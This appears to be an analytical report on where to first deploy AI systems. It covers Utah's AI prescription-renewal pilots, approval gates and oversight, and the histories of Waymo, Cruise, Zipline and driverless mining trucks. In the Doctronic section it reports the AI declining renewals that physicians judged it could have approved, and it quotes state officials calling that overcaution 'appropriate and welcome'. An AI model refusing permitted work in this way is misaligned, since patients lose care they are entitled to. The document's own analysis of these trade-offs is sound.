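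Doctronic also seems to have given little weight to need when it chose Utah. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose the state partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox." Doctronic's proposal emphasizes rural counties with few doctors, but anyone in Utah with a listed prescription can use the service, including someone in Salt Lake City who doesn't want to wait for an appointment. To test the argument from need, the state would have to count how many users live in places with few doctors.

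### What a gate can prove

The Doctronic agreement specifies what will be measured but not the scores required to pass. Legion's AI passes its review stages only if physicians agree with it in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

To pass the first gate, Legion can have at most four disagreements, since five would put agreement at exactly 98 percent. The highest disagreement rate p that remains plausible after four disagreements is the one that satisfies

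probability of 4 or fewer disagreements in 250, given p = 0.05

The upper bound is about 3.6 percent, more than twice the observed rate of 1.6 percent. This calculation extends the rule of three to records with at least one event. The same method gives the other limit below, and the last two columns show how often a system would pass by chance.

| Gate | Disagreements allowed | Highest plausible true rate after a bare pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 percent | Chance of passing if it is 3 percent |
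|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 requests, over 98 percent agreement | 4 | 3.6 percent | 89 percent | 13 percent |
| 1,000 requests, over 99 percent agreement | 9 | 1.6 percent | 46 percent | Almost none |

The second gate stops nearly every system with a 3 percent disagreement rate, and a system needs a rate of about half a percent to pass comfortably. But patients in this stage may have taken the drug before a physician looks at the case, so the state relies on the weaker first gate to decide who can be exposed to that risk.

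Agreement between the physician and the AI is also a poor measure of patients' health, because both can approve a drug that harms the patient or disagree about a harmless one. In the Nairobi trial, better-rated decisions did not measurably improve patients' health. The reviewing physician in Utah also works from the information the AI collects. If the AI fails to ask about a recent fall, the physician may approve a blood thinner without knowing about the patient's head injury, and the case will still count as an agreement.

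A better gate would include patient outcomes. For example, the state could check how many of Doctronic's patients were still taking the drug three months later and how many had gone to a hospital, then compare them with similar people who renewed through a doctor's office. With only 250 patients, though, the comparison could easily miss a rare serious harm.

The evidence from before the launch was weaker still. Doctronic's proposal relied on its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's 81 percent of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2 percent of the time, but renewing a drug for a chronic condition is a different task. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that Utah should have demanded data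 on renewals before the launch. Doctronic could have collected that data through silent running, by comparing the AI's answers with those of American doctors, who approve refill requests every day.

### Doctronic's first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes results the state published in May 2026 from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 percent of the time. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

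Out of 100 requests, then, the AI would recommend renewing about 72. The first physician would question six or seven of these, and about two would still lack any physician's approval after the second review. Of the 28 the AI did not recommend renewing, physicians would agree with it on 19 and think it overly cautious on nine. The Office calls overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome" in the state's data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

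The 97 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because only the questioned renewals got a second opinion, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two physicians each objected to a random 9 percent of renewals, both would object to the same renewal less than 1 percent of the time. Counting agreement whenever either physician approved would then give a rate over 99 percent, whatever the quality of the renewals. A fairer check would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician.

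Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, which affects how high the true disagreement rate could be. If there were 50 requests, the AI recommended about 36 renewals and the first physician questioned about three of them, so the true rate could be as high as 20 percent. If there were 500, it could be as high as about 12 percent.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations, and they might lose work or favor with their employer if the pilot failed. They did question one recommendation in eleven, so they were not simply approving everything. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, pointed out that the pilot originally had no plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, and according to slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, physicians agreed with the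 AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging about the AI, but it raises a question about Legion's gates. If two careful physicians disagree about 9 percent of renewals, no AI can reach 98 percent agreement with both of them. Legion's simpler drug list may produce fewer disagreements, but the state should find out how often physicians agree on those drugs before relying on the 98 percent figure.

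Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first stage. Few patients may have signed up, or the state may not yet have been satisfied, since officials had said Doctronic must show consistent safety before moving on. In July the company told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. Measuring safety first makes sense, but the state should know whether the system helps anyone before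 it accepts the extra risk of removing the physician.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that officials had in effect said, "no, you don't have a say in it."

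The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Officials said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also denied any financial interest in the outcome, reminded the board that its role was advisory, and invited it to review the data and future proposals.

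The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger. Physician approval made the first stage much like an ordinary online refill service, provided the physicians read the cases carefully. But the board was mainly objecting to unsupervised renewals, and the state offered no evidence that those would be safe. The state's promise to cancel if Doctronic missed its benchmarks was also weak, because the agreement has no passing scores for them.

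Other critics focused on the later stages. In a letter supporting the board, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned that physician supervision can turn into rubber-stamping when a clinic values speed. The American College of Physicians (ACP) opposed letting an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

Defenders of the pilot can reply that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board describes. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests, and many people go without drugs because they can't get an appointment. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI licensing, attributes much of the opposition to doctors' economic fears. Some doctors may have such fears and could still be right about blood thinners.

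The state should have consulted the board before launch, when members could have raised their objections to particular drugs and the list was still easy to change. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board and said the pilot would give the board a chance to learn. Officials and the board have since set up a joint working group. The state has also recruited outside clinicians to the Utah Department of Commerce's Clinical AI Advisory Network, which reviews proposals and helps decide what evidence companies should provide.

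### Health records and people without a doctor

On May 6 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published a memorandum on one of the critics' main complaints, that Doctronic's AI can't access patients' full medical records. The AI uses a dispensing record, which shows the drugs a patient has collected but not a decline in kidney function, a new pregnancy or a hospital doctor's advice to stop taking a drug.

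The Office considered three options:

- **Require records.** The AI could renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who would start one.
- **Encourage records.** Doctronic would recommend one of those steps on the first or second visit and ask patients who declined for their reason, but they could still get a renewal.
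- **Change nothing.**

The Office recommended encouragement, largely to protect access. An estimated 10 to 25 percent or so of American adults have no primary care provider, and one estimate for Utah is 22 percent. These people may have no record to retrieve, yet they are among those the pilot could help most. The Office also argued that many existing services renew drugs with limited information. Utah pharmacists, for example, may dispense a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's approval.

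That comparison is fair up to a point, and the Office acknowledged its limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past test results are also most useful for long-term illness, which Doctronic's pilot is almost entirely about.

The access argument is weaker than the 22 percent figure makes it look. Even under the strict option, a person without a doctor could get a renewal by accepting the free video appointment. The option would shut out only people who had no retrievable record and refused the appointment, and nobody knows how many there are. The strict option would also be less protective than it sounds, because a video call can't measure kidney function.

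The Office's other proposals cast doubt on another of its arguments, that requiring records would add little safety because the drug list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. The proposals called for recent test results for several drugs on the list, which suggests that the patient's record matters for them. For two blood thinners and clopidogrel, which prevents clots, the Office proposed current laboratory results, questions about bleeding before every refill, a first refill of only 30 days and a physician visit at about 90 days. It proposed a blood test within 30 days for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and regular physician visits for those on long-term prednisone. It also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs.

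A better rule might therefore vary by drug. The AI could renew an allergy spray without a record, but not a blood thinner. People without a doctor would keep most of the benefit, and the strictest checks would apply where missing information is most likely to kill someone.

The memorandum also dealt with liability. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. These terms conflicted with the state's agreement, under which patients kept their legal remedies. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. By October it had applied the lesson to its contract with Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its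 terms of service to limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and required it to submit those terms for review before launch.

### Sandboxes and real-world testing in Europe

Utah's sandbox suspends rules that would otherwise forbid a service, while a sandbox under the European Union's AI Act of 2024 mainly gives a developer supervised help with following the rules. The developer and a national authority agree on a plan. If the developer keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it doesn't face administrative fines for breaking the Act, but it is still liable for harm to other people. The authority can suspend or end the trial if nobody can find an effective way to reduce a serious risk.

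The Act gave every member state until August 2, 2026 to have a sandbox running. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to extend this deadline to August 2, 2027. They also agreed to delay the main duties for high-risk AI until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also allows developers to test some high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox, in areas such as hiring and credit. These rules are stricter than Utah's in several ways. A test can last up to six months and be extended once for another six. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test.

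One useful condition for a first task is that people can undo the AI's mistakes. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom an AI wrongly rejected if somebody notices before the job is filled. A physician can cancel a prescription before the patient collects it, but not after the patient has taken the pills. Doctronic's first stage would probably meet this condition, but its second would only if the review came within hours. In Europe, software that prescribes drugs would normally also count as a medical device, so separate rules on clinical studies would apply.

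Under the EU AI Act, if the authority doesn't respond to a testing plan within 30 days, the developer can generally treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. An understaffed authority could therefore approve a risky trial without reading the plan. The Act also sets no general cap on the number of people in a test and no standard a system must meet before wider use, so the authority has to put both in the plan.

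### How gates fail

A gate can fail if officials choose the pass mark after seeing the results. After seeing Doctronic's five-month figures, they could choose 90 percent agreement with the first physician, and the company would pass. If they had chosen Legion's 98 percent in advance, Doctronic would have failed even with the second physician's help. Neither number is obviously right, so officials need to set the pass mark before they see the results. They also need to decide in advance what counts as agreement, who judges it and how many cases are required.

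A fixed gate can also save time. At a 9 percent disagreement rate, the fifth disagreement would come after about 56 recommendations, so reviewers would know that the system had failed a 98 percent test without waiting for the 250th. A system that fails a gate should normally stay under its current supervision. A stopping rule is for more serious events, such as a death that the AI may have caused, and should halt new renewals while someone investigates.

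Developers can also weaken a gate by changing the system or the review. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. That might help patients, but the count of reviewed cases should restart for the kinds of cases that changed. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in the second stage, whereas the agreement calls for a review of every case. Checking 10 percent of 1,000 cases would mean 100 reviews, and finding no failures would rule out failure rates above 3 percent, instead of the 0.3 percent possible if every case were reviewed.

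Reviewers who approve by habit are harder to detect because they make the results look better. When a gate is based on agreement, a company therefore benefits from having careless reviewers. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 5 percent of renewals. It has less than a 1 percent chance of passing Legion's first gate if a physician reads every case carefully and objects to every mistake, but about an 80 percent chance if the physician reads only a quarter of the cases properly and approves the rest.

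The state can test reviewers by secretly adding, say, 20 cases with a known error and counting how many they catch, as long as nobody sends those prescriptions to a pharmacy. Reviewers could also make their own decision before seeing the AI's. Both methods take physicians' time, but they are needed only while someone is using the agreement rate to decide whether to loosen supervision.

The most serious failure is that nobody who wants to stop a trial has the power to. In Utah, the medical board wanted to stop the pilot but could only advise. The Office can stop it, but its job is to run pilots, and in its slides it asked the board for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. The state licensing division has agreed not to take action against the company for the permitted renewals. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and a state can't waive federal law, but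 the agency has indicated it will take a hands-off approach. One solution is to give the board, or an independent safety committee, the power to order a 30-day pause that the Office could lift only by publishing its reasons.

Expansion puts more pressure on the same few officials. Utah added three pilots in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026): Nolla's, another for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans. The involvement of outside evaluators, reported in Stevens (2026), *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, should help. Doctronic hopes to add injected drugs and has talked to regulators in Arizona. Mello warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger one. A new class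 of drugs should start at the first gate, and a company that has to halt in one state should have to tell the others.

Stopping can also hurt patients. Under Doctronic's agreement, the company's legal protection ends when it receives notice of termination, and a patient relying on the service could run out of blood pressure pills that week. A permission should therefore specify who takes over unfinished requests. Doctronic says it has more than 100 physicians in Utah, so it could promise that one of them would handle each request within a day. The state could test that promise before launch by ordering an unannounced practice halt and timing how long the AI takes to stop prescribing and how long a physician takes to call the first waiting patient.

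## How the choice worked out for self-driving cars and delivery drones

Utah's prescribing pilots are too recent to show the long-term results of choosing a particular first setting. Self-driving cars, delivery drones and driverless mine trucks have longer histories, and their developers have tried all four kinds of setting.

| Developer | First setting | Main attraction | Position in late 2026 |
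|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Phoenix suburbs, from 2017 (easy commercial market) | Simple driving and few rules | Driverless taxis in about 14 American cities |
| Cruise | San Francisco (hard test ground) | Frequent unusual situations | Closed, after General Motors stopped funding its taxis in 2024 |
| Zipline | Rural Rwanda, from 2016 (high-need niche) | Urgent need for blood and little air traffic | Medical deliveries in Africa, shopping in the United States |
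| Rio Tinto and other mining companies | Iron ore mines in Western Australia, from 2008 (closed site) | No public access and expensive labor | Routine use, still inside mines |

### Waymo's slow start in an easy place

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and first offered rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Bisnow's *How Phoenix Became The Self-Driving Car Capital Of The Country* lists the area's attractions, including very little rain or ice, few potholes and plenty of wide streets. Arizona also made permission easy to get. In 2015 its governor ordered state agencies to take any steps necessary to support self-driving cars on public roads.

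Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* describes how its author expected Waymo to earn some revenue, gain experience, cover the whole Phoenix area and then move on to other sunny, sprawling cities. Instead, Waymo took three and a half years to launch a fully driverless commercial service, which covered only a small part of the suburbs.

The likely reason is that the streets that suited the software were bad for a taxi business. People in the Phoenix suburbs live far apart, and nearly all of them own cars. They might have paid for a ride to the airport, but Waymo didn't go there, perhaps because the drop-off area was too chaotic for its software. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, could afford to wait, but a company with less money might have had to close or move to harder streets before its cars were ready.

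| Waymo's step | Date | Time since the first public rides |
|---|---|---|
| First public rides in the Phoenix suburbs, with a human at the wheel | April 2017 | |
| Driverless commercial service in part of those suburbs | October 2020 | 3.5 years |
| Public test rides in San Francisco, with a human at the wheel | August 2021 | 4.3 years |
| Driverless rides for employees in San Francisco | March 2022 | 4.9 years |
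| Public rides on freeways | November 2025 | 8.6 years |
| Public driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa | September 2026 | 9.4 years |

Waymo moved through later cities much faster. In San Francisco it removed the human driver seven months after the first public test rides, though the driverless cars at first avoided the crowded downtown and carried only employees. In July 2026 Waymo was still preparing to start driverless rides for employees in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. By September 2 it was opening the service to the public in all three cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

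This looks like good evidence that experience in the suburbs transferred to the city, though that experience can't account for all of Waymo's progress. In Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay*, its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, credits the earlier cities with letting the company deploy in new ones "quickly and with confidence." But Waymo had also driven test cars around the San Francisco Bay Area for years and simulated billions of miles. And in early 2022 it was giving only hundreds of rides a week in Phoenix, so its experience with real passengers was limited.

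Some conditions, such as snow, required new equipment as well as new practice. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes heated, self-cleaning sensors and software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice and slows the car when its tires lose grip. The company sent cars to upstate New York, the Sierra Nevada and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, practiced skids on closed courses and simulated rare storms. By October 2025 it had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow. Even after 90,000 miles without an injury, the true injury crash rate could still be almost nine times that of human drivers, so most of the evidence of safety has to come from closed courses and simulations. Waymo opened its Denver service to the public just before its first winter there.

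### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that people driving the same distance on similar streets would have had about 1,023 crashes that hurt someone. Its cars had about 182, or 82 percent fewer. They had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 Waymo calculates for human drivers. These totals include crashes that were someone else's fault.

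The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 for humans. A car that never runs a red light can avoid most intersection crashes by itself, but it can do less about a distracted driver behind it.

These are the company's own calculations, but independent researchers reached a similar overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, so the researchers read 736 crash reports and kept the 22 percent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million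 miles between 2021 and 2024, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers.

The two analyses disagree about individual cities.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS's result for all reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 76 percent fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 35 percent fewer |
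| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 71 percent fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 4 percent more |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | Not studied |

By Waymo's figures, human drivers' injury crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while the rate for Waymo's cars is only a fifth higher. The cars would then do the most good per mile in San Francisco. But according to IIHS, their advantage over human drivers was much smaller there than in Phoenix. The two analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark to match the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, which matters a lot in a city with both quiet hills and a packed downtown. The Austin sample was small. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do is strong, but it is not a reliable basis for ranking cities.

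Very little of Waymo's safety advantage comes from having newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which the company had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two other limits of the IIHS study. Driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people are in them who could be hurt. And Waymo's driverless taxis did not use freeways during the study, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's own benchmark also leaves out freeways. The company's total mileage has only now come close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a test of fatal crashes, and three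 crashes with serious injuries or deaths are too few to give a precise death rate.

### Problems that crash rates miss

A driverless car can do serious harm without hitting anything. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, until a deputy constable got in and drove it away. If a stopped Waymo delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the company's crash rate won't include that death. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

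Self-driving cars have also had problems with school buses. American drivers must stop when a bus displays flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had finished updating its software in November 2025, but most of the violations came after that, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

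Human drivers probably pass stopped school buses illegally more often than Waymo's cars do. An American association of school transportation officials estimates that people do so more than 40 million times a year, or about once every 80,000 miles. Waymo's 25 recorded violations come to roughly one per 1.2 million miles in those two cities. The counts aren't really comparable, since the national estimate comes from bus drivers who note every violation they see on one day. Unlike a human driver's carelessness, a software fault affects every car that runs the software, and one good repair should remove it from all of them, so violations after the repair are worrying even if they are rare.

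Waymo didn't solve this problem in the Phoenix suburbs, which also have school buses. One reason may be that it drove so little there. If the early service gave 500 five-mile rides a week, its cars covered 130,000 miles a year. At one violation per 1.2 million miles, the first would have taken about nine years.

Self-driving cars have had the most trouble on freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and a year later it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. This was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After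 A Series Of Incidents*. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, describes a driverless Waymo that tried to pass a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic. On city streets, the cars get little practice with patrol cars slowing traffic, and even less with road crews working beside traffic moving at 65 miles per hour.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every state, although the order covered only California. That was the right decision, because the same software was driving everywhere. Waymo could withdraw from freeways without closing its city services because it had treated permission to drive on freeways separately. In Dallas, where service opened to everyone in August, the company was still planning driverless freeway tests before offering those routes to the public.

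### Cruise and the argument for hard streets

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) owned, tested its cars in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote in 2017 that they met challenging situations there "up to 46 times more often" than cars tested elsewhere. Forty-six was the largest ratio for any kind of situation, and the others may have been much smaller. But his reasoning was sound, and in 2017 a trained driver sat behind the wheel to catch the software's mistakes.

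For several years the results seemed to support him. Waymo's project was four years older than Cruise, but Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, a month before Waymo first carried employees there without a driver. In August 2023 California let both companies charge for driverless rides around the clock. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

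On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misread the crash as a side impact, after which the taxi was supposed to pull over, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

A human driver caused the first collision, and it is unclear whether anyone could have stopped the taxi in time to avoid the second. Cruise was responsible for the dragging, which happened because the taxi pulled over, a sensible response to most crashes, while a person was under it. Engineers could have found this fault at a closed track by putting a dummy under a car, but they would have had to think of the situation first. The argument for hard streets is that they produce situations nobody has thought of. In this case,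 the fault was discovered when the taxi dragged a bystander who had never agreed to the test.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Officials said Cruise had shown them video of the first impact but not the dragging. Cruise said it had tried to play the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed a bad internet connection for the failed playback and did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. But it found that they had failed to mention the dragging when the video didn't show it, and it described poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials.

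Cruise recalled its 950 cars, and Vogt resigned in November 2023. A year later the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000. In December 2024 GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxis.

If Cruise had fully described the dragging on the first day, it would probably still have had to take its cars off the road for a time, but it is much less certain that it would have lost everything. Regulators can work with a company whose car has a fault if they believe what it tells them about the repair, and Waymo has kept operating through several recalls.

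Vogt's argument was also about where to test, and it doesn't justify running hundreds of cars without drivers. Cruise could have kept testing in San Francisco but waited longer to remove the drivers, or limited the driverless fleet to 20 cars. It would still have met more unusual situations per mile than anyone testing in the suburbs.

### Zipline and Rwanda's blood supply

Zipline, an American drone company, made its first deliveries of blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016. Its chief executive, Keller Rinaudo Cliffton, said the company chose Rwanda because need was high and the airspace was "relatively empty." Blood spoils, hospitals can't predict which type they will need, and mountain roads are slow. When a hospital sends an order, staff at a distribution center launch a small plane from a catapult. The plane drops the package by parachute and flies back.

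Rwanda's airspace was emptier than its land, which has about 500 people per square kilometer, ten times the limit for the farmland flight in the earlier drone risk assessment. Choosing Rwanda therefore reduced the risk of hitting an aircraft much more than the risk of hitting a person. Zipline had to reduce the risk to people in other ways, such as fitting parachutes to slow a failing drone's descent.

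Nisingizwe, Ndishimye and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of unmanned aerial vehicle (drone) delivery on blood product delivery time and wastage in Rwanda*, studied 12,733 orders delivered between March 2017 and December 2019. The average drone delivery took about 50 minutes, which was 79 minutes faster than the estimated driving time and 98 minutes faster than past road deliveries. The time saved at individual hospitals ranged from 3 to 211 minutes, so even in a country with great need, some hospitals saved almost no time.

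The study also tracked how much blood hospitals threw away. A hospital that can get blood within the hour needs to keep less of each type in stock. The number of expired units fell by about seven a month, and after a year it was 67 percent lower than the earlier trend would have predicted. This is fairly good evidence, but the study had no random assignment, so anything else that improved hospitals' stock-keeping at the same time could account for part of the change.

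Deaths are the most important outcome, and Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues found in *Leapfrogging for Last-Mile Delivery in Health Care* that deaths from heavy bleeding after childbirth fell by about half in hospitals with drones. Hospitals started to receive drones at different times, so they compared the change at hospitals that had just joined with the change over the same period at hospitals that still relied on roads. This comparison removes any improvement that reached all hospitals equally, such as a national training program, but not one that happened to arrive at a hospital along with the drones. Such deaths are also rare at any single hospital, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Even an effect half as large would be a better result for patients than most of the medical AI trials have found.

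American approvals came slowly. In May 2020 the FAA let Zipline carry protective equipment for a hospital group in North Carolina during the Covid pandemic. Zipline received an air carrier certificate in June 2022. In September 2023, almost seven years after the first Rwandan delivery, the FAA allowed its drones to fly beyond their operators' sight around Salt Lake City without people on the ground watching for other aircraft.

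It is hard to tell how much the Rwandan record counted in those decisions. It was certainly relevant to whether the engines, parachutes and navigation worked, since the planes were much the same. By early 2025 Zipline reported more than 100 million miles of flight, nearly all of it in Africa, without a serious injury. At about 60 miles per hour, that is 1.7 million hours. By the rule of three, the true rate of deaths on the ground is probably below 1.8 per million hours. That is close to the regulators' target of one, and few developers of risky systems have come as near to proving their safety by use alone.

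But the empty skies that made Rwanda attractive also meant that Zipline learned little there about avoiding other aircraft. For American airspace, it developed a system that detects approaching planes with microphones and steers away from them, which its years of flying in Rwanda could not validate. Its deliveries for Walmart later used a different aircraft, which hovers high above a house and lowers the package on a line. Much of the evidence about the old plane does not apply to the new one. Zipline's experience of running a service transferred better than its flight record. By the time it applied in the United States, its staff had already maintained a fleet, dealt with a national aviation authority and run a service that doctors depended on at night.

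### Driverless trucks in Australian mines

The mining company Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in 2008 in the Pilbara, a hot and remote region of Western Australia. Drivers there are expensive because companies have to fly them in and house them, and a driverless truck doesn't have to stop for breaks. By early 2018 Rio Tinto's driverless fleet had moved more than a billion tonnes of material, and each truck ran about 700 hours more in the previous year than a truck with a driver. The company said the trucks had caused no injuries.

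Driverless mining trucks have had accidents. In 2014, a worker at Jimblebar, a mine run by another company, BHP, turned a water cart into the path of a driverless truck, which hit it. In 2019, two driverless trucks collided at the same mine after heavy rain. The first accident involved a person who did not anticipate what the machine would do, and the second involved a changed road surface. Both problems also occur on public roads. The safety record is still very good, partly because the trucks took people out of the most dangerous seats in the mine, a benefit that would remain even if the trucks drove no better than people.

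Very little of it carried over to ordinary traffic. A mine's trucks follow mapped roads that the company built for them. Every other vehicle carries equipment that reports its position, and a truck that detects something it can't account for can stop until a controller looks into it. On a public road, other people don't carry transmitters, and stopping caused the trouble in Dallas.

If anything, knowledge moved from driverless cars to mines. Caterpillar, which makes mine trucks, sponsored the Carnegie Mellon University team that won a 2007 US government race for driverless cars in a mock city. The university and the company then set out to adapt the car's technology for mines. Waymo's engineers came largely from such races and had no background in mining.

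The mines are still a reasonable first setting, because driverless trucks are useful there even if they are never used anywhere else. A developer should choose a closed site because the system is worth having there, and treat anything that carries over to other settings as a bonus.

### What four histories can't settle

Location alone does not explain why Waymo survived and Cruise failed. Uber also tested self-driving cars around Phoenix, with the same wide roads and dry weather as Waymo. In March 2018 one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the employee at the wheel had been looking at a phone. Uber's software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The Board criticized Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's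 lack of oversight, which came with the permissive rules that had attracted developers. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

Waymo has driven more than 80 million miles in and around San Francisco, on many of the streets where Cruise failed. Cruise failed in the hard setting and another company failed in the easy one, but Waymo succeeded in both. The setting therefore can't fully explain the results, and these cases don't show how much it contributed.

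The companies differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of where they deployed first. Waymo had a head start, its own sensors and a very profitable parent company. GM also spent heavily on Cruise, but it had a car business to protect and less patience after the crash. Waymo publishes the distance its cars drive without a human, which no law requires, whereas Cruise's managers treated officials as opponents. Careful managers may also be more likely to choose quiet suburbs, so better results there could be due to their care rather than the location.

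Luck also played a part. At the rate for human drivers in Waymo's figures, a fleet would average about one crash with a serious injury or death every five million miles. A fleet that has driven only a few million miles may therefore have had one or none largely by chance. Nobody can know whether a Waymo would have handled the aftermath better if the woman in San Francisco had landed in front of one.

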